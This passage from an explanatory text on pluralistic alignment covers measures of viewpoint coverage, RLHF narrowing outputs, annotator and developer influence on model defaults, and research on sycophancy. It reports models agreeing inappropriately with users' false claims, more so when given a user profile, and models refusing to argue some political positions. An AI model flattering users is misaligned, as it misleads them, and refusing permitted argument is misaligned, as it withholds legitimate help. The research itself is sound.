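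The first aim takes its name from the *Overton window*, the political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues call an answer reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. Wu and Bodhwani score a reply on two fractions. *Coverage* is the share of the reasonable views that the reply includes, and *validity* is the share of the reply's views that are reasonable. A reply that presents A, B and a ban on all private cars, which nobody in this population supports, scores 2/3 on both. Without validity, a model could raise its score by inventing more positions.

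A common measure for the distributional aim is the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's shares and people's. A model that always answers A is 0.5 away from the population above. The distance can be small even when the model omits an answer that some people would choose. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, people split 70%, 20% and 10% between three answers, and a model gives them 70%, 30% and 0% of the time. The distance is only 0.1, but the model never gives the answer that one person in ten would choose. A model that gave the answers 60%, 30% and 10% of the time would also be 0.1 away, but would include all three.

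The test for steering is whether the instruction brings the model closer to the people it names:

improvement = distance before steering − distance after steering

Suppose residents with limited mobility choose A, B and C 20%, 50% and 30% of the time. A model that always answers A is 0.8 away from them. If we ask it to answer as they would and it switches to C every time, it is still 0.7 away. It has changed its answer completely and become only 0.1 more accurate. (If the viewpoint is a value such as "put access first", there may be no survey to compare with, and people who understand the value have to judge whether the answer follows from it.)

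A model can achieve one of these aims and fail at the others. If it explains views A, B and C in every reply, it covers them all, but it doesn't answer A half the time and C a fifth of the time. If it does answer in those proportions, each reader sees only one view. A model that can do either may still be unable to argue well for C when asked.

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues suggest the Overton aim for advice, steering for customised writing, and the distributional aim for simulating a population, for instance to try out a survey. Matching proportions would be an odd way to give advice, since one person in five would hear only the case for C.

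### How a perfect average can hide errors about each group

A model that matches "the population" may misrepresent everyone in it. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size and a model that gets them the wrong way round:

| | People who favour the option | Model's prediction | Total variation distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group 1 | 80% | 20% | 0.6 |
| Group 2 | 20% | 80% | 0.6 |
| Both together | 50% | 50% | 0 |

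For group 1, the prediction is 0.6 too low for the option and 0.6 too high against it. These errors add up to 1.2, and half of that is 0.6. Group 2's errors are the same size in the opposite direction, so they cancel out in the total, much as Ann's and Ben's preferences did in a pooled reward. Wu and Bodhwani present this as a mathematical possibility and don't claim to have found a model that behaves this way.

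The remedy is to check each group separately, but this requires enough people in each one. With 1,000 respondents, a share of 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. If we divide the respondents into 40 groups of 25, the standard error in each group is 10 points. That is precise enough to catch a reversal from 80% to 20%, but not most smaller errors.

### What researchers have tested

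Wu and Bodhwani collected 70 works on these aims and closely related ones. They coded each by its aim and by the people whose judgments define success. Only 29 specified both clearly enough to qualify. Some count more than once, so the table has 38 entries.

| Aim | Whole population | Countries or regions | Subgroups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 |

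They found no qualifying work that tests whether a reply covers the views people in a particular country or subgroup consider defensible. This gap matters because reasonable positions may differ between places, for example between a dense city and a farming county on car-free streets. To fill it, they propose asking several well-sampled groups the same question and recording which positions each group finds defensible.

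The zero for steering towards a whole population seems less important, since people usually steer a model towards one part of the population. The zeros also depend on strict rules for classifying studies. For example, one of the Overton studies used only American participants, but it counts under "whole population" because it didn't compare countries. The search wasn't exhaustive, and no second coder independently coded the works.

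### Three ways to build such a model

The easiest method is to put a viewpoint in the prompt. This can be a label ("answer as someone who drives to work"), a longer description, or examples of real people's judgments. To cover several views, a developer can collect answers from different prompts and ask the model to merge them into one reply. To match the proportions of views in a population, the developer can predict each group's answers and average them, weighted by group size. The model doesn't change, so it is easy to add or revise a viewpoint. But a prompt with only a label makes the model rely on whatever it associates with drivers, without the evidence of some drivers' views that examples provide.

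Another method combines specialised models. In Modular Pluralism, a 2024 system by Shangbin Feng and colleagues, separate models learn from texts by different communities, and another model uses their output to write the final reply. To predict proportions, a developer can take a weighted average of the specialised models' probabilities:

P(y) = α₁P₁(y) + α₂P₂(y) + … + α_K P_K(y)

The weights α add up to one, and they are hard to choose. Suppose each of the three positions on car-free streets has one model, and all the models have equal weight. Each position then gets a third of the total. If the developer adds a second model that favours C, C's share rises to a half, although nobody's opinion has changed. With equal weights, the shares therefore depend on how she divides up the communities. No choice of weights can include the views of a community that she left out.

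The remaining method trains a single model on the full range of people's answers. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, gathered more than 90 tasks with many valid answers, such as predicting one person's survey responses or writing poems in a given form. They then trained the model as follows:

1. Each training text starts with a description of the task, followed by several answers in random order. A fifth of the time, they leave out the description.
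2. The model predicts each answer from the description and the answers before it. Only its predictions of the answers count towards the loss.
3. It goes through the data once, which limits memorisation.

When the model predicts the first answer, it has only the description, so it does best by spreading its probability over all the answers people might give. By the fifth answer, it may have learned something about this particular person and can narrow its prediction. The same training therefore encourages both matching proportions and steering.

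The loss (the same logarithmic loss as in distributional preference learning) is lowest on average when the model's probability for each answer equals the share of people who give it. For the population that splits 50–30–20, a model that predicts those shares has an average loss of 1.03. A model that gives A 90% and the others 5% each has an average loss of 1.55, even though it correctly identifies the most popular answer.

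### Whether preference training narrows outputs

RLHF doesn't have this property. Suppose the reference model already answers A, B and C in the right proportions, 50%, 30% and 20%, and annotators' choices follow the same proportions, so that they choose A over B by 50 to 30 and A over C by 50 to 20. A's Bradley-Terry score is then 0.51 higher than B's and 0.92 higher than C's. If the penalty for drifting from the reference model has strength β = 1, training raises A's share from 50% to 66%. With β = 0.1, the share rises to 99.6%. Training exaggerates A's lead even though the reward model has learned exactly how popular each answer is.

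Several measurements fit this account. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues compared models' answers to survey questions with people's, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when a model gives each answer as often as people do. For the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the distance from Americans' answers rose from 0.37 before post-training (the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant) to 0.53 after it. For Gemma, it rose from 0.36 to 0.52. For GPT-3, the distance fell on a personality questionnaire, but the researchers were unsure whether one of the two versions they compared was a post-trained version of the other.

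Sorensen, Newman and colleagues later tested three newer model families on seven datasets. They write that the instruction-tuned versions were further from the target proportions on every task, but their figures show one exception in 21 comparisons, for Llama on a task about drawing from an urn. Instruction tuning also made models worse at adapting to examples, significantly lowering accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raising it in 7. But on ordinary tests of ability, it raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2.

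They also asked each model for 100 answers to each of 22 open-ended tasks and counted the distinct valid ones:

| Model | Given a description | Given a description and three examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretrained only | 5.8 | 44.2 |
| Instruction-tuned | 11.7 | 20.7 |
| Spectrum Tuning | 36.7 | 49.2 |

Pretrained models had trouble following a description without examples, while instruction-tuned models mostly gave valid answers but repeated themselves. Spectrum Tuning did better on both counts. It also matched target proportions better than the pretrained model in 10 of the 21 comparisons and worse in only one. But it made models less capable than ordinary instruction tuning did, and they often ignored requests such as "in five words". Instruction tuning usually combines imitation of good answers with training on preferences, so we can't tell from these comparisons how much of the narrowing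 is due to the preference training.

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that much of the apparent loss of diversity after post-training is harmless. They collected five replies to each of 434 contested yes-or-no questions from versions of Llama 2, and had GPT-4 classify each reply as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". The pretrained model usually took one side, but the side varied between replies. The chat version's replies were consistent and mostly "both". On a separate set of open-ended questions, when the pretrained model's replies contained information missing from the chat version's, they tended to be unhelpful. Post-training had therefore made the replies more alike, but each one covered more of the range of views.

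This doesn't contradict the other results. A survey question makes the model pick one answer, so a narrower distribution of answers leaves out some people's views. In an open-ended reply, a model that always says "both" may be more useful than one that picks a side at random. But "both" is a low standard, since people often hold more than two positions. Another limitation is that Lake and colleagues tested a small model from 2023.

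### How much of the range models cover

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured coverage by asking people whether they felt represented. They recruited 1,208 Americans, chosen to resemble the country's population, and gave each three of 60 contested questions. Participants wrote their own views, rated from 1 to 5 how well replies from eight models represented those views, and voted on at least ten other participants' statements. An algorithm grouped people who had voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint. A reply covered a viewpoint if that group's average rating was at least 4.

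The models, all from late 2024 or the first half of 2025, covered 39% of viewpoints on average, ranging from 35% to 42%. Together, the eight models' replies covered 69%. A model that covered exactly one viewpoint per question would score 17%.

The study identified six viewpoints on gun control. The model o4-mini covered two of them, the most common one (stricter laws, held by about 61% of participants) and a mixed position (about 5%), which gives a coverage of 2/6, or 33%. A second version of the score weights each viewpoint by how many people hold it, which raises o4-mini's coverage to 66%. The other seven models covered none of the six viewpoints.

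It seems unlikely that seven models failed to mention stricter gun laws. People rate how fully a reply represents their perspective. Someone who wants stricter laws might give a 3 to a reply that states her case fairly and then gives the other side as much space. A low score can therefore mean that the reply left out her view or that it gave both sides equal space, and even an ideal summary of the debate might not reach 100%.

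The unweighted score also depends heavily on very small groups. About 60 people answered each question, and the published figures for a question on gay conversion imply that at least 11 of its 13 "viewpoints" had only one participant each. Every one of these counts as much as the large majority's view. The weighted score avoids this, and the models average 48% on it. That is still disappointing, because covering only the largest group on each question would score 52%, more than seven of the eight models achieved.

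Poole-Dayan and colleagues also had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, predict participants' ratings on 15 of the questions, so that developers could test new models without another survey. They report a rank correlation of 0.88 between the predicted and human results. But they replaced the human ratings for only one model at a time, so seven of the eight scores in each comparison came from people. If we rank all eight models by their predicted scores, the correlation with the human ranking is only about 0.26. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, ranks first on predicted scores but second from last on human ratings. The predictions are therefore a weak basis for choosing between models, though the models' scores were close together.

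Replies that seem politically neutral don't necessarily cover more views, because a bland reply can avoid offending people without representing what any of them think. Across seven models, those that people had judged more neutral in an earlier study tended to have lower coverage (a correlation of −0.41). With so few models, though, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would arise by chance more than a third of the time.

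Other researchers start from what people write unprompted. Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, break real discussions into separate claims and check which of them a model's reply includes. They found that models covered fewer views once a user had revealed her own. Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, compare models' outputs with individual human responses without first sorting them into opinions, which lets the researchers look for things a list of opinions would miss, such as events or relationships that people include in stories and models don't.

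### Objections and replies

A model that presents several views can create a *false balance* by making a fringe position look as well supported as the mainstream one. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues suggest including in the reply how much support or evidence each view has, although they note that language models are bad at expressing certainty. Their definition of "reasonable" makes the problem worse because a factual error could qualify if enough people believe it, though they allow developers to impose further restrictions. It would be simpler to use the Overton aim only where several answers can be valid, and to treat popular false claims about vaccines or election results as errors.

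Steering can produce caricatures. A model asked to answer as an older rural man may exaggerate what it associates with that label and treat a varied group as though it had one opinion. Wu and Bodhwani recommend including questions that different groups answer in nearly the same way, since a model that invents a difference there is relying on a stereotype. They also recommend rewording the label to see whether the answer changes, and comparing the results with real answers from the group. These checks can catch caricatures but can't replace a profile of the individual.

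It is also unclear who should decide which views are reasonable. Surveys can partly replace the developer's judgment, as in the American study, where participants' votes defined the viewpoints. But someone still has to choose whom to survey and how much support a view needs. If the threshold is 25%, C is excluded from the debate about car-free streets, and a reply that mentions only A and B gets full marks. Wu and Bodhwani propose recording who suggested each view, who judged it defensible and who disagreed, so that others can challenge the choice of views.

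Without such a process, a model's training sets the boundary anyway. *POW* (2025) tested which political positions models would argue for. Most would present fairly extreme left-liberal arguments. But most were unwilling or unable to present authoritarian arguments, whether left-wing or right-wing, or arguments that were economically right-wing and socially liberal. There may be good reasons to refuse some authoritarian requests, but it is hard to think of one for refusing to argue for free markets and civil liberties. The range of positions that Meta's Llama would argue for grew with each version from the second to the fourth.

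Finally, covering every view can overload the reader. The chat model's replies to Lake and colleagues' yes-or-no questions were about 11 times as long as the pretrained model's. The American study found between seven and ten viewpoints per question on average, and few people who ask about car-free streets want to read ten positions. But wider coverage doesn't always require a longer reply. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026) describes models trained with reinforcement learning to present several perspectives without being told to. These models represented diverse views better than larger models prompted to do so, and their replies were substantially shorter. A chatbot could also keep its first reply short by starting with the most widely held positions and offering the rest on request, but readers who never asked would miss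 the minority's view.

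## Whose values current models carry

When a user doesn't ask for a particular viewpoint, a chatbot uses its defaults, which affect how blunt it is, what it refuses and which views it presents as reasonable. A fairly small number of people determine these defaults: the annotators a developer hires, the researchers who instruct them and the employees who write the model's rules.

### From annotators to defaults

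*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) examines the public documents on six families of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba to find out who decided how the models should behave. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired 40 contractors, most of them in Southeast Asia (53%) or the United States (17%). Three-quarters were under 35, and 90% had a degree. OpenAI chose them partly for agreeing with its researchers about which content was sensitive and which replies were better. Anthropic didn't screen the American crowd workers behind an early version of Claude for agreement, but 68% of them were white and more than 70% had a degree.

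Screening annotators for agreement with the researchers can turn a minority view into a model's default. Suppose 40% of applicants share the researchers' view about a type of sensitive request. If 90% of them pass the screening and only 30% of the others do, people with that view make up two-thirds of the annotators. Suppose also that the model was equally likely to give either of two replies before training, and that the penalty for drifting from the original model is weak (β = 0.1). After RLHF, the model gives the researchers' preferred reply 99.9% of the time, compared with about 2% if there had been no screening. Testing whether applicants can read carefully makes sense, but researchers can't use a test of agreement to tell a careless applicant from one with different values.

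Labelling guidelines can also settle matters of taste. Anthropic's early crowd workers interpreted "helpful" and "harmless" largely as they saw fit, but Alibaba's labelling criteria for Qwen 2.5 include conciseness, so even a labeller who prefers long replies would have to mark them down. Meta removed data with too many emojis or overly apologetic replies when preparing Llama 3. OpenAI told InstructGPT's annotators to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when evaluating the finished model.

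Developers sometimes lose more information when they process the answers. OpenAI encouraged annotators to report ties but dropped them from the training comparisons. Anthropic discarded comparisons in which the annotator expressed only the weakest available preference. If seven in ten annotators slightly prefer A and three in ten strongly prefer B, discarding the slight preferences leaves only the votes for B. For Llama 2, Meta instead trained the reward model to score two replies further apart when the annotator's preference was stronger.

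Developers now rely less on human annotators. In Anthropic's constitutional method, a model generates training data by following written principles, and Meta reported that most of Llama 3's training data came from models. This gives more influence to whoever writes the principles. According to Chalkidis, all six model families still follow helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the aims set out in a 2021 paper by researchers at Anthropic, and no document states who chose the objectives for half of them. Public information about annotators has also become scarce since 2022.

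Xu and colleagues suggest correcting an unbalanced pool of annotators by reweighting judgments and setting quotas for under-represented groups. If people under 35 supply 75% of the judgments but make up 40% of users, reweighting would count each of their judgments as 0.53 and each judgment from an older person as 2.4. But reweighting requires a record of who the annotators were, and it can't restore views that the screening removed.

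### What opinion surveys can show

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine language models with 60 demographic groups in the US. Its test, OpinionQA, uses 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys and compares the probabilities a model gives to the answers with how people in each group responded. The gap between the models and the public was about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. Models trained on human feedback were closer to liberal, well-educated and wealthier people. Asking a model to answer as a member of a particular group didn't remove the mismatch.

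This fits what OpenAI reported about its annotators' education, but it doesn't show that the annotators caused the shift, because their guidelines could have caused it too.

GlobalOpinionQA, which Durmus published with different colleagues the same year, extended the comparison to 2,556 questions from international surveys. By default, the model they tested gave answers closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. When they asked it to answer as someone from another country would, its answers moved closer to that country's but sometimes relied on stereotypes. Translating the questions into another language didn't reliably bring its answers closer to those of that language's speakers.

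Later research cast doubt on such comparisons. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) found that the order and lettering of the options strongly influenced models' answers, which looked close to random guesses once the order was randomised. A model that guesses can seem to represent a group just because the group is divided. On a yes-or-no question, a model that answers each way half the time has a total variation distance of only 0.05 from a group that splits 55–45, but 0.4 from one that splits 90–10. A researcher could then conclude that the model shares the first group's values when it is only guessing.

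Another problem is that people rarely give chatbots multiple-choice questions. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found that models often answered differently when they didn't have to pick an option. Survey matching can still show that one version of a model leans further in some direction than another, provided the lean persists after rewording and reordering. But it doesn't show how the model will advise someone about her marriage. A closer match isn't always better, either, since a model that matched a population perfectly would also reproduce its prejudices.

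### Asking people which replies they prefer

PRISM, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues published in 2024, gets closer to how people use chatbots. Its 1,500 participants from 75 countries held live conversations with 21 models and rated the replies. A newer dataset, Community Alignment, comes from Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They compare the two with the data Anthropic released in 2022:

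| | Anthropic's data | PRISM | Community Alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per annotator | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Links each judgment to an annotator | No | Yes | Yes |

PRISM's participants came from many countries, but nearly all of its comparisons are in English. Community Alignment covers only five countries (the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India). But at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can measure directly how much annotators disagree. Annotators also explained 44% of their choices.

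Before collecting this dataset, Zhang and colleagues ran a separate survey of 15,000 people, with a nationally representative sample from each of the five countries. Participants chose among four replies to everyday requests, such as help with writing or travel plans. One reply came straight from a Llama model. The researchers prepared the other three, one balanced and two that expressed opposite values. Most of the opposing pairs contrasted traditional and religious values with secular ones, or economic and physical security with individual self-expression.

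The researchers gave each participant a score from 0 to 1 on each dimension, then had a GPT-4o-based judge score 21 models' replies to the same requests. Participants' scores centred on the balanced position and spread widely around it. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell on the secular and self-expressive side, in a region that included only 41% of participants' scores.

Some of the spread between people is probably noise. Each participant saw 20 requests, and about 70% of all the requests concerned these dimensions, so a score on one dimension may rest on only about seven choices. Someone who chose at random among the three prepared replies would score 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.15. The main analysis also left out every case where a participant chose the Llama reply, so it may miss some cases where a typical model reply already suited the participant.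 The models' shared lean is harder to explain as noise, although a bias in the judge could have contributed to it. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may differ.

If models rarely express a value, people can't choose it, and developers can't learn who prefers it. In the researchers' example, a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some users would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model never writes the religious reply, even a personalised reward can't reveal who would have chosen it.

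Zhang and colleagues found that only 15% of sets of four ordinary replies included at least one that expressed traditional values, and 30% included at least one that emphasised security. When they asked a model to write four replies at once that represented "diverse values", the figures rose to 60% and 53%. Models fine-tuned on ordinary replies, including PRISM's, beat the original model at expressing a chosen value only about half the time, while models fine-tuned on the more varied replies beat it about 70% to 90% of the time. The same automated judge picked the training replies and scored the results, so the experiment shows that more varied replies help models learn a value, but not that people liked those replies more.

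### What developers fix and what they leave open

OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) gives every instruction one of five levels of authority, and a higher level overrides a lower one.

| Level | Who can change it | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Root | Nobody during a conversation | Refusing to help make biological weapons |
| System | OpenAI | Rules that vary with the product or the user's age |
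| Developer | The business building on the model | A business's instructions for its own app |
| User | Users or developers, by explicit instruction | Staying objective |
| Guideline | Users or developers, even by implication | Not swearing, unless the user asks for a realistic pirate |

In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says that tone and style can adapt to context, but truthfulness and objectivity shouldn't "quietly drift". The company has also promised that personalisation in ChatGPT will never override anything above guideline level. Under these rules, ChatGPT can infer from Ann's history that she likes short replies. It shouldn't infer that she wants its account of a political dispute to favour her side, but she can explicitly ask for one that does.

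The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution also separates fixed limits from defaults. The fixed limits are a short list of hard constraints on matters such as mass-casualty weapons and sexual material involving children. Operators (the businesses that build products on Claude) can adjust many defaults, and users can adjust some of them within what the operator allows. For instance, a user can ask Claude to swear or to give harsher feedback. Anthropic wants Claude to give balanced information on contested political questions and not volunteer an opinion, but operators can change this default.

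The companies differ more in how they want a model to handle cases the rules don't settle. Anthropic generally prefers cultivating good values and judgment to writing strict rules. OpenAI doesn't want its models to decide which instructions to obey based on their own view of what is good for society, because the company would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". That choice limits how much of OpenAI's moral outlook the model applies, but the company still sets the limits. Anyone at OpenAI can propose changes, and a group of staff from across the company approves them. One of the document's stated goals is to protect OpenAI from legal and reputational harm, which its users might not put first.

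A model may not follow the rules written for it. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow its rules, and in March 2026 it released a set of test scenarios on which newer models did better than older ones. A high score would show that a model carries the values OpenAI chose, but not how many other people share them.

### How public input changed the rules

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. About half of the resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own, and it put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues report in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) that a model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias than one trained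 on Anthropic's version and performed similarly on language and maths. Anthropic didn't adopt the whole document, but it later added a principle about respecting disability rights, which Chalkidis thinks most likely came from this exercise.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a similar effort with about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Participants ranked four replies to each of several prompts on sensitive topics and explained their choices. A reasoning model then ranked the same replies by how well they followed the Model Spec. Its rankings agreed with participants' about 80% of the time and differed most on politics, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

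If OpenAI counted agreement pair by pair, random rankings would score 50%. The 80% figure would also be easier to interpret next to the rate at which participants agreed with one another, because no single set of rules can match everyone when people disagree. OpenAI admits that its ranking model had already learned from human preferences, which could affect how it interprets the rules. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, the other countries averaged fewer than 40 participants each, and everyone had to be able to read English.

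OpenAI had a reasoning model propose rule changes and keep those that improved agreement with participants' rankings. A researcher also read the responses and drafted changes. In one conversation, the researcher noticed that people would want the chatbot to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. Staff then reviewed the proposals, but OpenAI didn't show participants the final versions to check that it had understood their views.

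LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reported that OpenAI revised its guidance on political content after the exercise. OpenAI did not adopt proposals to allow tailored political content or erotica, according to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a commercial summary. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the exercise led to several improvements to the sections on safety limits and truth-seeking in the September 2025 version of the Model Spec. Later revisions added rules for users under 18 and, in August 2026, guidance on handling false premises.

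OpenAI had reasons for not simply following the participants, who judged individual replies. Someone who approved of a persuasive political message wouldn't have considered what happens when a chatbot writes millions of them. But the decision was still entirely the company's. By mid-October, it had announced that it would allow erotica in ChatGPT after all. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, defended this by saying that OpenAI is "not the elected moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025).

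### Who should choose the defaults

The philosopher Iason Gabriel, in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), argues that developers should build AI systems to follow fair principles that people can endorse despite their differing moral beliefs, rather than look for the one true moral theory and build that in. Even someone who had found the true theory would be imposing it on people who reasonably believe something else. Fair principles might come from existing agreement, for example about human rights, from asking which principles people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society, or from a fair procedure for combining people's views.

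Anthropic's first constitution drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The company defended that choice by noting that people from different legal and cultural backgrounds drafted the declaration.

The main difficulty is that people can agree on a principle without agreeing on what it requires. Few people object to a chatbot being helpful, harmless and truthful, but they disagree about what it should do when these aims conflict. Chalkidis found that developers rarely explain how to rank them. Gabriel's approach seems most useful for setting outer limits on what a chatbot will do, such as refusing to help with torture, where people broadly agree on specific rules.

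Supporters of democratic input argue that people who live with a rule should have a say in it, and that philosophers imagining what people would agree to can't replace asking them. The exercises at OpenAI and Anthropic show that this is feasible, but each company chose the participants and could reject what they said. A more democratic process would need a way to bind the company and to decide whose votes count when a model serves people in many countries. Xu and colleagues suggest learning from courts, which issue one binding ruling but also publish the dissenting judges' reasons. A developer could publish the objections to each rule, so that people could reopen the question with a record of the losing side's arguments.

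Altman's remark suggests letting adults choose instead. OpenAI gives the businesses that build on its models wide latitude, partly because it expects those that restrict users too much to lose customers. People could then choose between companies as well as settings, and get a chatbot that suits them without having to win a vote.

That argument holds only if the alternatives differ. If all 21 models in Zhang and colleagues' study lean the same way, someone with traditional religious values gains little by switching between them. She can still ask for what she wants, but many people never change a default. Letting users choose also leaves out everyone else the system affects. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, gives the example of predictive policing, where the police might be entirely satisfied with a system that the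 communities most affected have the least power to correct. He concludes that we should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what downsides, and that institutions have to keep renegotiating the answer.

There may be no neutral default that would let a developer avoid the dispute. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, a chatbot asked for a tobacco company's business plan should write it without first questioning the ethics of the business. Someone who thinks an adviser should raise moral concerns could reasonably object to that, but if the chatbot did raise them, someone who finds unrequested moral advice insulting could object. Similarly, the grieving user will get a religious reply, a secular one, or a mixture that may please neither religious nor secular readers.

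Defaults can differ in how partisan they are. A religious user can more easily correct a secular reply that invites her to mention her faith than one that treats faith as a symptom of grief. Developers can also leave fewer people with a default they dislike by asking about preferences early and making the settings easy to find.

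## Where adapting to the user should stop

A chatbot that adapts to each user can mistake facts for tastes, which is the opposite of the error in a pooled reward, where tastes are treated as facts about the replies. If Ann likes short replies and believes that vaccines cause autism, the chatbot should keep its replies short but correct her belief about vaccines. *Sycophancy* means agreeing with or flattering a user who needs correction or qualification, and a system that knows more about the user has more opportunities to do it. The chatbot should also stop adapting to Ann when what she wants would harm someone else.

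### Which claims a chatbot should challenge

Researchers often measure sycophancy by how often a model agrees with the user, which makes agreeing with a true statement look like a failure. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., Meta, October 2026) labels the user's claim before judging the reply.

| Label | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valid | Accurate and well supported | The Earth orbits the Sun |
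| Partially valid | True in part, but missing an important qualification | Cutting all carbs is the healthiest diet |
| Invalid | The evidence refutes it | The Great Wall is visible from space |
| Unsupported | Could have evidence behind it, but doesn't | Turmeric cures arthritis |
| Contested | Evidence on both sides, and experts disagree | Remote work is more productive |
| Religious or value-based | Rests on faith or moral outlook, so evidence is the wrong test | – |
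| Unverifiable | About the user's own experience | My boss yelled at me today |

A model should engage respectfully with value-based claims without endorsing or challenging them. The researchers divide unverifiable claims into grounded ones, which plausibly come from the user's real life, and distorted ones, which would worry a mental health professional, such as a belief that large groups are coordinating against the user. A claim counts as grounded unless it has specific features of this kind, even if it is unusual or hard to prove.

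A language model then rates the reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. If the reply doesn't challenge a claim it should have challenged, the model labels it *inappropriate agreement*. Even a cautious reply can get this label. In one example, a user asks how vaccines cause autism, and the chatbot replies that the science is "complex and still debated" without stating the scientific consensus.

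This grader agreed with the majority of three human raters, all study authors, on 92% of 299 replies, and with a panel of experts on 93% of another 99. It needs a reference answer, so it can't measure sycophancy on questions of taste, advice or values that lack one.

### Whether people reward agreement

A common explanation for sycophancy is that annotators prefer replies that agree with them, and RLHF passes this preference on to the model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for this preference in three datasets: Anthropic's 2022 comparisons, Chatbot Arena votes, and the five-country Community Alignment dataset. They checked whether the replies people chose were more or less agreeable than the ones people rejected.

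| Dataset | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

The researchers conclude that the preference for agreement is weak, and often largest where agreement is appropriate. For valid factual claims, the gap was about 14 points in the first two datasets and 4 in the third. Chatbot Arena fits this conclusion less well than the other datasets. When its users made invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, the gap was 23.4 points, compared with −2.3 in Community Alignment. The researchers suggest that Arena visitors may pick the reply they like, while Community Alignment's annotators may have given more weight to values. Three of the study's authors also helped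 create Community Alignment, but its gap was still the smallest under two other graders.

RLHF can still exaggerate a small lead, as it did with the answers about car-free streets. Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable reply about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. By the same calculation with β = 0.1, a model that originally gave the agreeable reply half the time would give it about 97% of the time after training on either of the first two datasets, and 73% after training on the third. Real replies also differ in many other ways, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train models on these datasets, so they can't say how much of the preference would remain after training.

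The researchers trained a model with an automated judge in place of annotators. They asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small Llama model trained to promote one of these values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% when the instructions promoted its opposite. Promoting the value led to more inappropriate agreement than promoting its opposite for all 20 values tested, but the researchers had picked those values because they seemed likely to encourage agreement. Among 20 values picked at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. Developers therefore have reason to read the instructions they give an automated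 judge, though the experiment can't show how often such instructions encourage inappropriate agreement.

### What a user profile does to the answer

To study personalisation, Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to get a model to agree with one of 953 synthetic personas. The messages covered facts, moral judgments, the user's view of herself, her work and the nature of AI. All the claims were invalid, contested or unverifiable, so the test can detect failure to push back but not needless disagreement. Fourteen models answered the same messages with different material in their context.

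| Material before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement, in points |
| --- | --- |
| One-paragraph profile matching the user | +6.97 |
| Matching profile, then a long conversation with the same persona | +3.53 |
| Matching profile, then a long conversation about science and maths | +2.42 |
| Long conversation revealing a persona, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Someone else's profile | Little change |
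| Long conversation about science and maths, no profile | −1.45 |

The models agreed inappropriately about 22% of the time without any of this material, so the matching profile raised the rate by roughly a third. The rate rose for every model, but the increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini, so a large increase is evidently avoidable.

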